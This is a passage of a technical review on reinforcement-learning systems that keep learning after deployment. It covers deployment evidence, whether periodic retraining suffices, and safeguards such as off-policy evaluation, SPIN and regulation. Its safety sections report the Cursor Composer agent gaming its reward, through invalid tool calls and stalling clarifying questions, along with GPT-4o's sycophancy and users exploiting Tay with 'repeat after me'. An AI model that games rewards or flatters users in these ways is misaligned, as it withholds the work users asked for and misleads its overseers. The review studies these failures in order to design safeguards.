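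The updates also changed the objective. The original model learned to predict whether each customer would buy, whereas the updated one learned to rank whole lists, with more reward for quick sales to customers it had ranked highly. On stored data, 6.37 per cent of the 10,000 customers ranked highest by the frozen model were buyers. The share rose to 6.61 per cent with updates that kept the original objective, and to 7.56 per cent with the full method. Fresh data alone thus brought only a fifth of the improvement. Zhang did not test the new objective on old data alone. The paper reports identical scores for the full method after one update and after four, so either the later updates added nothing on this measure or one of the labels is wrong.

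Zhang takes the widening gap in total orders as evidence that the advantage compounds. But a constant advantage would also widen that gap, and once established, the gap grew roughly in a straight line, by 1.0 and 1.4 orders a day in the two provinces. The early lead in the more successful province also may not have come from updating. The updated group was already 12.5 per cent ahead in January, the first full month, but the system waits 30 days for outcomes. If the first update used only data from the test, both groups had the same model for most of that month. The January lead of 39 orders is about 1.5 standard errors, which could easily be chance. In the other province, the updated group trailed for about 70 days.

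There is also little sign that drift was harming the frozen model. In the 103 days before the test, the top tenth of its ranking contained about 44 per cent of the customers who bought within a week, and that share showed no downward trend.

A test at the shopping platform Taobao better isolated the effect of updating. *AIGQ* (Xu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that suggests searches on the app's homepage. For ten days, one group of users got a version with daily reinforcement learning updates and another got one without them. The updates consistently improved click rates and page views. The model's objective stayed the same, so a change in objective can't explain the difference, but the additional training might. Ten days is also too short to show how far a frozen version would eventually fall behind. The paper's larger figure, 10.31 per cent more orders, comes from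 a separate 30-day test of the whole system.

### The case for never stopping

*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) describes every agent as searching through a set of policies, either forever or until it settles on one. A problem counts as *continual reinforcement learning* if "the best agents never stop learning".

Behdin and colleagues illustrate this with a network of 64 parameters. The network keeps searching unless its step size shrinks to zero, in which case the parameters settle and learning ends. Whether a problem is continual depends on which policies the agent can represent and how it learns. For example, as a heat exchanger clogs, a valve controller without memory might need constant updates, while one with memory might not.

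Behdin and colleagues apply the definition to *measurable deployment*, their term for settings where the agent lacks the capacity, data or time to find an optimal policy but a trustworthy reward remains available after deployment. They conclude that the best agent must keep learning, because the world keeps changing and no policy within reach is right for all of it. In an experiment by Abel and colleagues where the environment kept switching, an agent with a constant step size consistently beat one that settled. Behdin and colleagues also cite a 2007 paper by Sutton, Koop and Silver, in which continued updating did better even in an unchanging environment, because the agent could observe only part of the environment's state.

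However, a conclusion about the best agents may not apply to the learner a company has. Suppose one of two options always earns 0.2 more than the other, and they swap places at regular intervals. A fixed choice is wrong half the time and loses 0.1 per step on average. A learner that takes 50 steps to notice each swap loses 0.01 per step if swaps are 1,000 steps apart, but 0.125 if they are 80 steps apart. With swaps 80 steps apart, this learner would do better to stop learning, even though the best agent might still be one that keeps learning.

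The practical advice from Behdin and colleagues is more cautious than their conclusion. They tell companies to ask whether the reward keeps arriving, whether performance falls without intervention, and whether periodic retraining is costly, slow or insufficient. A company loses performance by freezing its policy only if all three are true. At Li Auto the reward kept arriving, but the frozen model showed no clear decline.

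### Is periodic retraining enough?

Behdin and colleagues accept that retraining is a form of learning, and they count it as continual if the system triggers it autonomously. They object to the usual practice because it limits updates to what engineers notice. An autonomous trigger can be as simple as the one in *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining*, which decides after each new batch of labelled data whether to update the model or wait.

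The length of the delay probably matters more than who decides. Cursor's models stay fixed between releases, so its method is a very frequent form of retraining. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) proposes a slower version, in which each A/B test of a new policy also collects the data for training the next one. *MARS Technical Report* (2026) describes a policy for Taobao's marketing pages that has been in service for three months with weekly retraining.

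How much a model suffers from less frequent updates depends on the model as well as on the drift. *Sequential Cohort Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) compared student admission policies updated at every stage with ones updated every two or three years. A neural network remained fairly stable with rarer updates, but a simpler logistic model got noticeably worse at several stages. In the ByteDance experiment with advertising clicks, updates every five hours brought most of the benefit. Retraining can therefore be enough when conditions change slowly compared with the schedule. The case for retraining is less convincing at Lyft, where a weekly schedule could have missed the whole New Year's surge.

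### Is broad pretraining enough?

Several famous reinforcement learners worked well with frozen policies, including AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and a controller for stratospheric balloons. Behdin and colleagues attribute this to environments that were stable or easy to simulate, and to deployments too short or too local for much drift. They see pretraining as only a start, but leave open whether a model could keep adapting indefinitely through its context, without changing its weights.

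One of their examples also supports the other side. A better method of transferring robot grasping from simulation to reality cut the real-world samples needed from 580,000 to 5,000. Behdin and colleagues reply that the robot still stops learning after deployment. But a robot that needs so few samples may need only occasional retraining. Composer's gains of 2 to 3 per cent likewise came on top of extensive training in simulation. They may be worthwhile at Cursor's scale, but they don't show that pretraining had left much to learn.

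### When the reward is rare or late

Some agents get little or no reward after deployment, and those that get none have nothing to learn from. In an example from Behdin and colleagues, a robot vacuum cleaner can get detailed feedback from instruments in a factory but only sporadic feedback in a home.

If the reward is merely late, an agent can learn from changes in estimated value along the way. Lyft, for example, updates a location's value after a single match instead of waiting for the end of the driver's shift. Taobao's search suggestions use a substitute reward, the click rate predicted by another model that is retrained every day. The prediction is available immediately, even for a suggestion that no user has seen, but the policy also learns the click model's errors. Delays may grow as systems take on longer tasks. Composer now gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but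 Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work for several hours before a user responds.

Li Auto's model learned from a reward that took 30 days to arrive and was zero for about 98.5 per cent of customers. Zhang suggests using earlier signals, such as bookings for test drives, to allow weekly or daily updates. Until then, the delay limits how well the model can follow short-lived changes. Promotions around Chinese New Year, for example, can shift the number of potential customers by 40 to 60 per cent and attract more people who are only browsing, but the holiday is over before the model learns which of them bought a car.

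## What goes wrong when a system learns in service, and what limits the damage?

Each time a system learns in service, a new policy replaces one that its operators had tested. The new policy may suit current conditions better, but it may also have learned something harmful.

### Is a fixed policy safer?

Behdin and colleagues reject the argument for freezing a policy so that engineers can test it for as long as they like before release, record where it fails and keep it out of those situations. They argue that the world keeps changing after the tests, so a fixed policy either deteriorates, perhaps dangerously, or needs people to intervene, which has its own risks. They also suggest that a learner could adjust to new safety rules without training from scratch.

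Engineers can rarely test a fixed policy exhaustively. A controller with 50 inputs, each rounded to ten levels, could meet 10⁵⁰ different situations, and engineers can try only a tiny sample. But because the policy doesn't change, an input that produced a wrong action in the laboratory will produce it again in service, so engineers can reproduce the failure and block it. If the system learns in service, an update may make that input harmless and a different one dangerous.

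Behdin and colleagues are right that a test in July is weak evidence of how a controller will behave in October, but worse performance is not always unsafe. When the weather turned cold, the frozen controller in the simulated university building wasted heating energy, which was expensive but not dangerous. Learning also doesn't protect a system from its first encounter with a hazard. Behdin and colleagues mention rare events with very bad outcomes, which an agent may treat as impossible, and an agent that learns only from its own experience can't learn from such an event until it has gone through one.

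Much of the extensive research on safe reinforcement learning offers little reassurance about drift, although people cite it as evidence that safety requires adaptation. *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) points out that earlier methods guaranteed safety only if the environment stayed the same.

### What did Tay learn?

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and took it offline 16 hours later because it was posting racist and sexist messages. Ingram (2016), in *Fortune*, quotes the company as explaining, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." How much Tay learned from hostile users is uncertain, although it became the best-known example of such users teaching a system.

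Anyone could make Tay post a text of their choice by writing "repeat after me", and many of the offensive messages came about this way. The flyingpenguin blog post *Repeat After Me* argues that users dictated to Tay, which is the opposite of Tay learning how people talk. Microsoft never said publicly whether the command was a built-in feature or a learned response.

Dictation can't explain everything Tay said. When someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay replied that it was made up. That reply could have come from text collected before the release, because Microsoft had also used public data to build Tay. Exploring Possibility Space (2016), another blog, links to an analysis that describes Tay as "toxic before human contact" and attributes this to poor filtering of the training text.

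Abusive replies would be better evidence of learning if they went to people who hadn't provoked them, on subjects that Tay had handled harmlessly a few hours earlier. Without that comparison, Tay is mainly an example of an organized group controlling what a system publishes. Microsoft employees quoted in BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* said that Tay had some filters for vulgarity but no safeguards against this kind of attack.

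Another risk of learning from users is that a small group can supply much of the training data. If one user in a hundred sends 50 times as many messages as each of the others, that user provides about a third of the data. Limiting each account to an equal share would reduce this to 1 per cent, unless attackers open more accounts.

### When the reward is wrong

Users can also mislead a system without meaning any harm. In April 2025 OpenAI began to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, three days after releasing it. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The update involved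 retraining rather than continuous learning, but part of its reward came from live users.

Giving user approval more weight can make training favour flattery. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 for quality and 50 per cent of users approve of it, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 80 per cent approve. If the reward is quality plus 0.2 times the approval rate, the honest answer gets 0.90 and the flattering one 0.86. If the weight on approval rises to 0.5, they get 1.05 and 1.10, so the flattering answer comes out ahead. If the model also changes what its users like, as recommenders did in simulations, their approval becomes an even less reliable measure of quality.

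In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described flaws that Cursor had found in the live reward of its coding agent, Composer. The agent calls tools, for example to read a file, and training at first discarded examples with an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail, to avoid the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting such calls as failures. Later, the agent began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. It made far fewer edits until Cursor noticed the decline and changed the reward.

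A simple example with invented numbers reproduces the second flaw. If a good edit earns 1, a bad edit earns −1 and a question earns 0, asking earns more on average than editing whenever the chance of a good edit is below 50 per cent. A question is sometimes the right response to an unclear request, so the behaviour can look sensible in any single conversation, and the problem is visible only in the overall rate of edits.

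Ali and colleagues ruled out a similar flaw when they designed the reward for their hotel cooling controller. If the controller earned extra reward for using less energy than its target, it could increase its reward by closing the valves while the rooms heated up. The reward therefore penalizes energy use above the target but gives no bonus for going below it.

### Faulty measurements become lessons

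A faulty sensor misleads a fixed controller only while the fault lasts, but a controller that learns can keep the effects in its parameters after the repair. In the Indiana house, misleading heating records may be why the learner's model implied that sunshine cools the house.

The hotel forecaster's five input gates limit a corrupt reading's effect on each parameter to about one learning step. But the forecaster takes 288 steps a day, so if a sensor slowly loses its calibration, its small errors can push the parameters in the same direction day after day, with no accurate readings to correct them.

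### Why a safety test expires

Most safety tests apply to one version of a policy. Suppose each update has a 5 per cent chance of being worse than the version it replaces, independently of the others. After 20 updates, the chance that at least one was worse is 64 per cent (1 − 0.95²⁰). At one release every five hours, Composer would go through 20 updates in about four days.

Stricter tests help, but they need more data. Keeping the total risk over 20 updates to 5 per cent requires a risk of about 0.25 per cent per update. Confirming an improvement of the same size then takes roughly 2.4 times as much data. A system that updates frequently therefore needs more data for each test but has less time to collect it.

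Small losses can also accumulate unnoticed if each version only has to match its predecessor. Suppose a test can't detect losses of 0.5 per cent or less, and each update lowers performance by 0.5 per cent. After 20 updates, performance is down by almost 10 per cent, although every version passed. Comparing each version with a fixed reference model as well would reveal the decline. It wouldn't show whether the network is losing its ability to learn, a problem known as plasticity loss.

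### Judging a new policy from old data

Testing a new policy on live users or equipment is risky, so engineers often try to estimate its performance from data collected under the old one. This is called *off-policy evaluation*. The usual method gives each record an *importance weight*, which corrects for the difference in how often the two policies would choose the recorded action.

Suppose an old recommender chose item A 80 per cent of the time and item B 20 per cent, and a new one would do the reverse. A earns 0.3 on average and B earns 0.5. Each record of A gets a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and each record of B a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. The weighted average is

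0.8 × 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 4 × 0.5 = 0.46

This is what the new policy would earn, although nobody has run it. When a policy takes many actions in a row, the weights multiply. For one past episode i, the estimate is

Ĵ_i(π) = Σ_t [Π_{l≤t} π(a_l|s_l) / β(a_l|s_l)] γ^t r_t

Here β is the old policy, π is the new one, and the product runs over all actions up to step t.

The estimate is correct on average but can be extremely noisy. A record in which the old recommender chose B ten times in a row gets a weight of 4¹⁰, or about a million, but such a run occurs about once in ten million tries. Most datasets contain no such run, so their estimates are usually too low, and the rare dataset with one gives an estimate that is far too high.

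The old policy must also have had a nonzero probability of choosing each action the new policy might take, and the system must have recorded that probability. The original rules at the cooling plants always produced the same action in the same situation, so no weighting could show what a different setting would have done.

Drift causes a separate problem, because importance weights correct for the choice of action but not for later changes in what an action earns. If B earned 0.5 in spring but earns 0.2 now, the spring records still give an estimate of 0.46 for the new recommender, which would now earn only 0.22.

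### Forecasting a policy's performance

*Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues, 2020) proposed extrapolating the trend in a policy's performance. Its method, Prognosticator, uses importance weights to estimate how a policy would have performed in each past episode. It then fits a curve to these estimates, extends the curve into the future and adjusts the policy to improve its predicted performance.

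Suppose one policy would have earned 10, 9, 8 and 7 in the last four months and another 4, 5, 6 and 7. The first has the better average, 8.5 against 5.5. If the trends are straight lines, however, the first will earn 6 next month and the second will earn 8. The forecast from a straight line is a weighted sum of the past results:

forecast = −0.5 × month 1 + 0 × month 2 + 0.5 × month 3 + 1 × month 4

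The first month has a negative weight because a poor result long ago makes the upward trend steeper. A learner that averages past results, or gives old ones less weight, can't account for this. But the forecast also amplifies noise. If the four estimates have independent errors of equal variance, the forecast's variance is six times that of a simple average.

In three simulations, Chandak and colleagues tested two versions of Prognosticator against two other learners, one that used only the newest data and one that used all past data equally. The tasks were recommending products to a user with seasonal interests, reaching a moving target and setting insulin doses for a patient whose body changes. As drift became faster, Prognosticator outperformed the other two learners on the first two tasks. On the insulin task, where importance weights were especially noisy, only the version of Prognosticator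 that reduced this noise did well. The published results use the best of 2,000 combinations of settings for each algorithm, and nobody could run such a search on a real patient.

The same method can maximize the average forecast performance over all episodes until the next update, which suits systems that are updated only occasionally. However, it assumes that each policy's performance changes smoothly, so it can't predict a sudden jump, such as one caused by a sensor recalibration. It also assumes that the system's own actions don't cause the drift.

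### When the policy causes the drift

In their 2022 paper on action-dependent drift, Chandak and colleagues use the example of a robot that can do its daily task by walking, which earns a reward of 8, or by running, which earns 10 but wears out its motors. Suppose each day of running lowers all later rewards by 1 per cent. From day 24 onwards, a robot that always runs earns less than 8 a day, and by day 48 a robot that always walks has earned more in total. But wear reduces the rewards for walking and running by the same proportion, so running still earns a worn robot more on any given day. A method that treats the wear as external, rather than as a result of running, will therefore select running every day and make the damage worse.

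Old data can hide the damage. If the robot mostly walked while collecting data, its estimated running performance fell only slowly, and extending that trend would underestimate how fast performance will fall once the robot runs every day.

The 2022 method, OPEN, therefore applies importance weights twice. The first correction estimates how the new policy would have performed in each episode. The second gives more weight to episodes in which the robot acted as the new policy would have, because the wear that followed resembles the wear this policy would cause. In symbols, the expected performance in the next episode is

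E_π[J_{i+1}(π) | J_i(π)] = E[ρ_i Ĵ_{i+1}(π)]

where ρ_i is the importance weight of the whole of episode i, and the average on the right is over data from the old policies with the same starting conditions. OPEN learns how performance in one episode depends on performance in the one before, and then applies this relation repeatedly to forecast future episodes.

An ordinary regression would underestimate the relation because its inputs are noisy estimates. If the noise is as large as the signal, the estimated slope is half the true slope. OPEN first predicts each input from the previous episode's estimate, which removes much of the noise.

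Chandak and colleagues tested OPEN on the walking robot, a car whose engine wears out, simulated diabetes patients and the dispatch of air ambulances. It often predicted future performance better than Prognosticator and methods that ignore drift. When drift was fast, its estimates were sometimes still very noisy. OPEN assumes that performance changes according to a fixed rule, and that a policy's past performance contains enough information to predict the next change. These assumptions might hold while a motor gradually wears out, but they would not hold if it suddenly broke.

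### Updating only when the evidence is strong

*Safe policy improvement* turns such forecasts into a rule for deciding on updates. The version by Chandak and colleagues, called SPIN, requires that with a chosen probability 1 − α, the updated system will do at least as well in a given future episode as the existing policy would have done:

Pr(ρ(new, k + δ) ≥ ρ(current, k + δ)) ≥ 1 − α

Here ρ is expected performance, k is the latest episode and δ is how far ahead the forecast looks. SPIN works in five steps:

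1. It splits the past data into two parts.
2. It uses the first part to search for the policy with the highest lower confidence bound on its forecast performance.
3. It uses the second part to calculate a lower bound for this candidate and an upper bound for the current policy.
4. It deploys the candidate only if the candidate's lower bound is higher than the current policy's upper bound.
5. It collects more data and starts again.

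For example, suppose the current policy has a forecast of 10 and an upper bound of 11.2, and a candidate has a forecast of 12 and a lower bound of 10.9. SPIN keeps the current policy, although the candidate is probably better. It would deploy the candidate if more data narrowed the two ranges enough.

SPIN tests a single finalist on separate data, which limits the chance of a candidate passing by luck to 2.5 per cent when the test uses a 97.5 per cent confidence bound. If SPIN instead used the same bound to compare 100 candidates that were all exactly as good as a current policy with known performance, the chance that at least one would falsely appear better would be 92 per cent, assuming independent estimates.

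To obtain the bounds, SPIN measures how far each past estimate lies from the fitted curve, randomly flips the signs of these errors and fits a new curve. Repeating this many times produces a range of plausible forecasts. This method, the wild bootstrap, works even if some episodes are much noisier than others, as often happens with importance weights.

The next table gives the share of cases in which the deployed policy did worse than the original in a simulated recommender. The target was at most 5 per cent.

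| Method | No drift | Slow drift | Medium drift | Fast drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 0.0% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
| Safety test that ignores drift | 0.0% | 19.8% | 15.3% | 11.9% |
| Forecast without a safety test | 9.4% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 38.6% |

The test that ignores drift failed most often when drift was slow. Faster drift made rewards more variable and widened the confidence ranges, so the test approved fewer updates. Slow drift can therefore mislead a test more than fast drift does. SPIN's failure rate slightly exceeded its target under medium and fast drift. This may be because its bounds are exact only with unlimited data, and because it reuses test records in later tests to save data.

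The safety test made SPIN more cautious. Without drift, SPIN improved on the original policy by 0.62, compared with 0.85 for the test that ignores drift. With slow drift, SPIN improved on it by 0.28 and the other test by 0.12. Chandak and colleagues also tested SPIN on simulated diabetes patients whose changes didn't fully fit its assumptions, and its failure rate again stayed near 5 per cent.

SPIN has the same main limits as Prognosticator, in that it assumes external drift without jumps and was tested only in simulation. It also defines safety relative to the current policy, so a policy that never changes always counts as safe, even if its performance deteriorates until it is dangerous. SPIN can prevent harmful updates, but something else has to detect when the current policy is no longer acceptable.

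### What each safeguard stops

Operators can combine several simpler safeguards.

| Safeguard | What it can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on each update | A large change caused by one bad reading | Many small changes in the same direction |
| Shadow mode | Implausible choices and mismatched inputs | Effects that appear only when the policy acts |
| Staged release | Common failures that appear quickly | Rare or slow harm |
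| Rollback | Further harm from a bad version | Harm already done |
| Fixed safety layer | Actions outside known limits | Harmful actions within those limits |
| Fallback policy | Loss of control after a detected failure | Failures that the monitor doesn't detect |

Limits on updates also slow useful adaptation. In the hotel studied by Ali and colleagues, a penalty for departing from the installed policy keeps each nightly update small. But each newly installed policy becomes the next reference point, so the controller could still change a lot over many nights. Before installing a candidate, the system scores it on Sundays left out of training. One of the four measures is the share of larger departures from the existing controller that go in the physically right direction, such as opening a valve further in a hot room. A departure in the right direction can still be too large, and the hotel's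 Sundays may not resemble its weekdays.

Shadow mode would have been little help against the flaws in Composer's reward, because users can't react to edits they never see. For the hotel, Ali and colleagues allow a controller to leave shadow mode after at least five hours if its predicted violation rate is below 40 per cent, or if an operator approves. Five hours is only part of a day, so an operator would need much longer to check the controller against different weather and occupancy. The system automatically returns a controller to shadow mode if the measured violation rate reaches 60 per cent.

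A staged release gives the new version to a small group first. If 1,000 users try it and none reports a particular harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent (with 95 per cent confidence), or 3,000 cases among a million users. A staged release can also miss a harm if it measures the wrong thing. OpenAI had tried the GPT-4o update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but their approval offered no protection because the training had rewarded approval too strongly. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

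The full rollback of GPT-4o took about a day, and it could not undo advice that users had already followed. A system that learns in service can relearn the bad behaviour after its old parameters are restored if records from the bad period stay in the training data or the faulty reward stays in place. The old version may also suit current conditions badly, especially after induced drift.

A fixed safety layer works best where engineers can state the limits in numbers, as they did for the hotel's valves. Even if the layer limits a valve to moving 10 percentage points every five minutes, the valve can go from closed to fully open in 50 minutes. The layer also fails if its sensors are wrong. To build such a layer for a chatbot, engineers would have to define harmful flattery precisely enough for a program to block it.

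A fallback policy depends on a monitor that can detect danger. Detection was easy in the simulated proxy that Hamadanian and colleagues studied, because long queues were a clear warning sign. The researchers stress that designers need to know how a system behaves to build such safeguards. Without an obvious warning sign, the fallback might never take over. The fallback can also become outdated, so operators need to test it regularly even if they rarely use it.

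Behdin and colleagues recommend testing how a learner responds to drift before release by deliberately changing its rewards, distorting its inputs or simulating concept drift. These tests can show whether the learner adapts too slowly or overreacts to a false signal, at least for the changes engineers anticipated.

Safeguards that rely on the same signal can fail together. If a faulty temperature sensor feeds the learner, the safety layer and the monitor that triggers the fallback, all three will use its wrong readings. The statistical estimate of energy use at Ali and colleagues' second hotel is a more independent check, because it uses no data from the forecaster or the valve controller. Comparing it with the building's main energy meter can therefore reveal a false saving that wouldn't show up in the controller's own reward. The comparison wouldn't reveal uncomfortable rooms, which need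 their own independent check.

### Rules for systems that keep learning

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of *high-risk* systems that keep learning in service to remove or reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, which it calls feedback loops. One example would be a hiring system that learns only from the people it recommended. The article also requires measures against attempts to manipulate training data, where appropriate. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, but an ordinary film recommender or a hotel's cooling controller would probably not qualify.

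Under the EU AI Act, high-risk systems must pass a conformity assessment, a check that they meet the Act's requirements, before they go on the market. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Under Article 43, a change made by continued learning doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation for the first assessment. The provider can't know what parameters the system will learn, so it would presumably have to describe the kinds of change it permits and the performance it guarantees. The Act doesn't specify how narrow that description has to be.

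These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

A law of December 2022 lets the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve future changes to a medical device together with the device, if the company submits a *predetermined change control plan*. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2024) recommends that the plan have three parts: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

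For example, a company that makes software for detecting strokes in brain scans might plan to retrain it whenever hospitals introduce a new type of scanner. The plan would specify the data, the retraining method and the accuracy that the new version has to reach. The company could then release the new version without another application, but only if it meets these conditions. Using the software to detect a different disease would normally require a new application.

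The plan can also cover updates a device makes automatically, but the company still has to state in advance what may change and how it will test the result. The FDA could therefore hardly approve a device that learns without limits from whatever data it receives.
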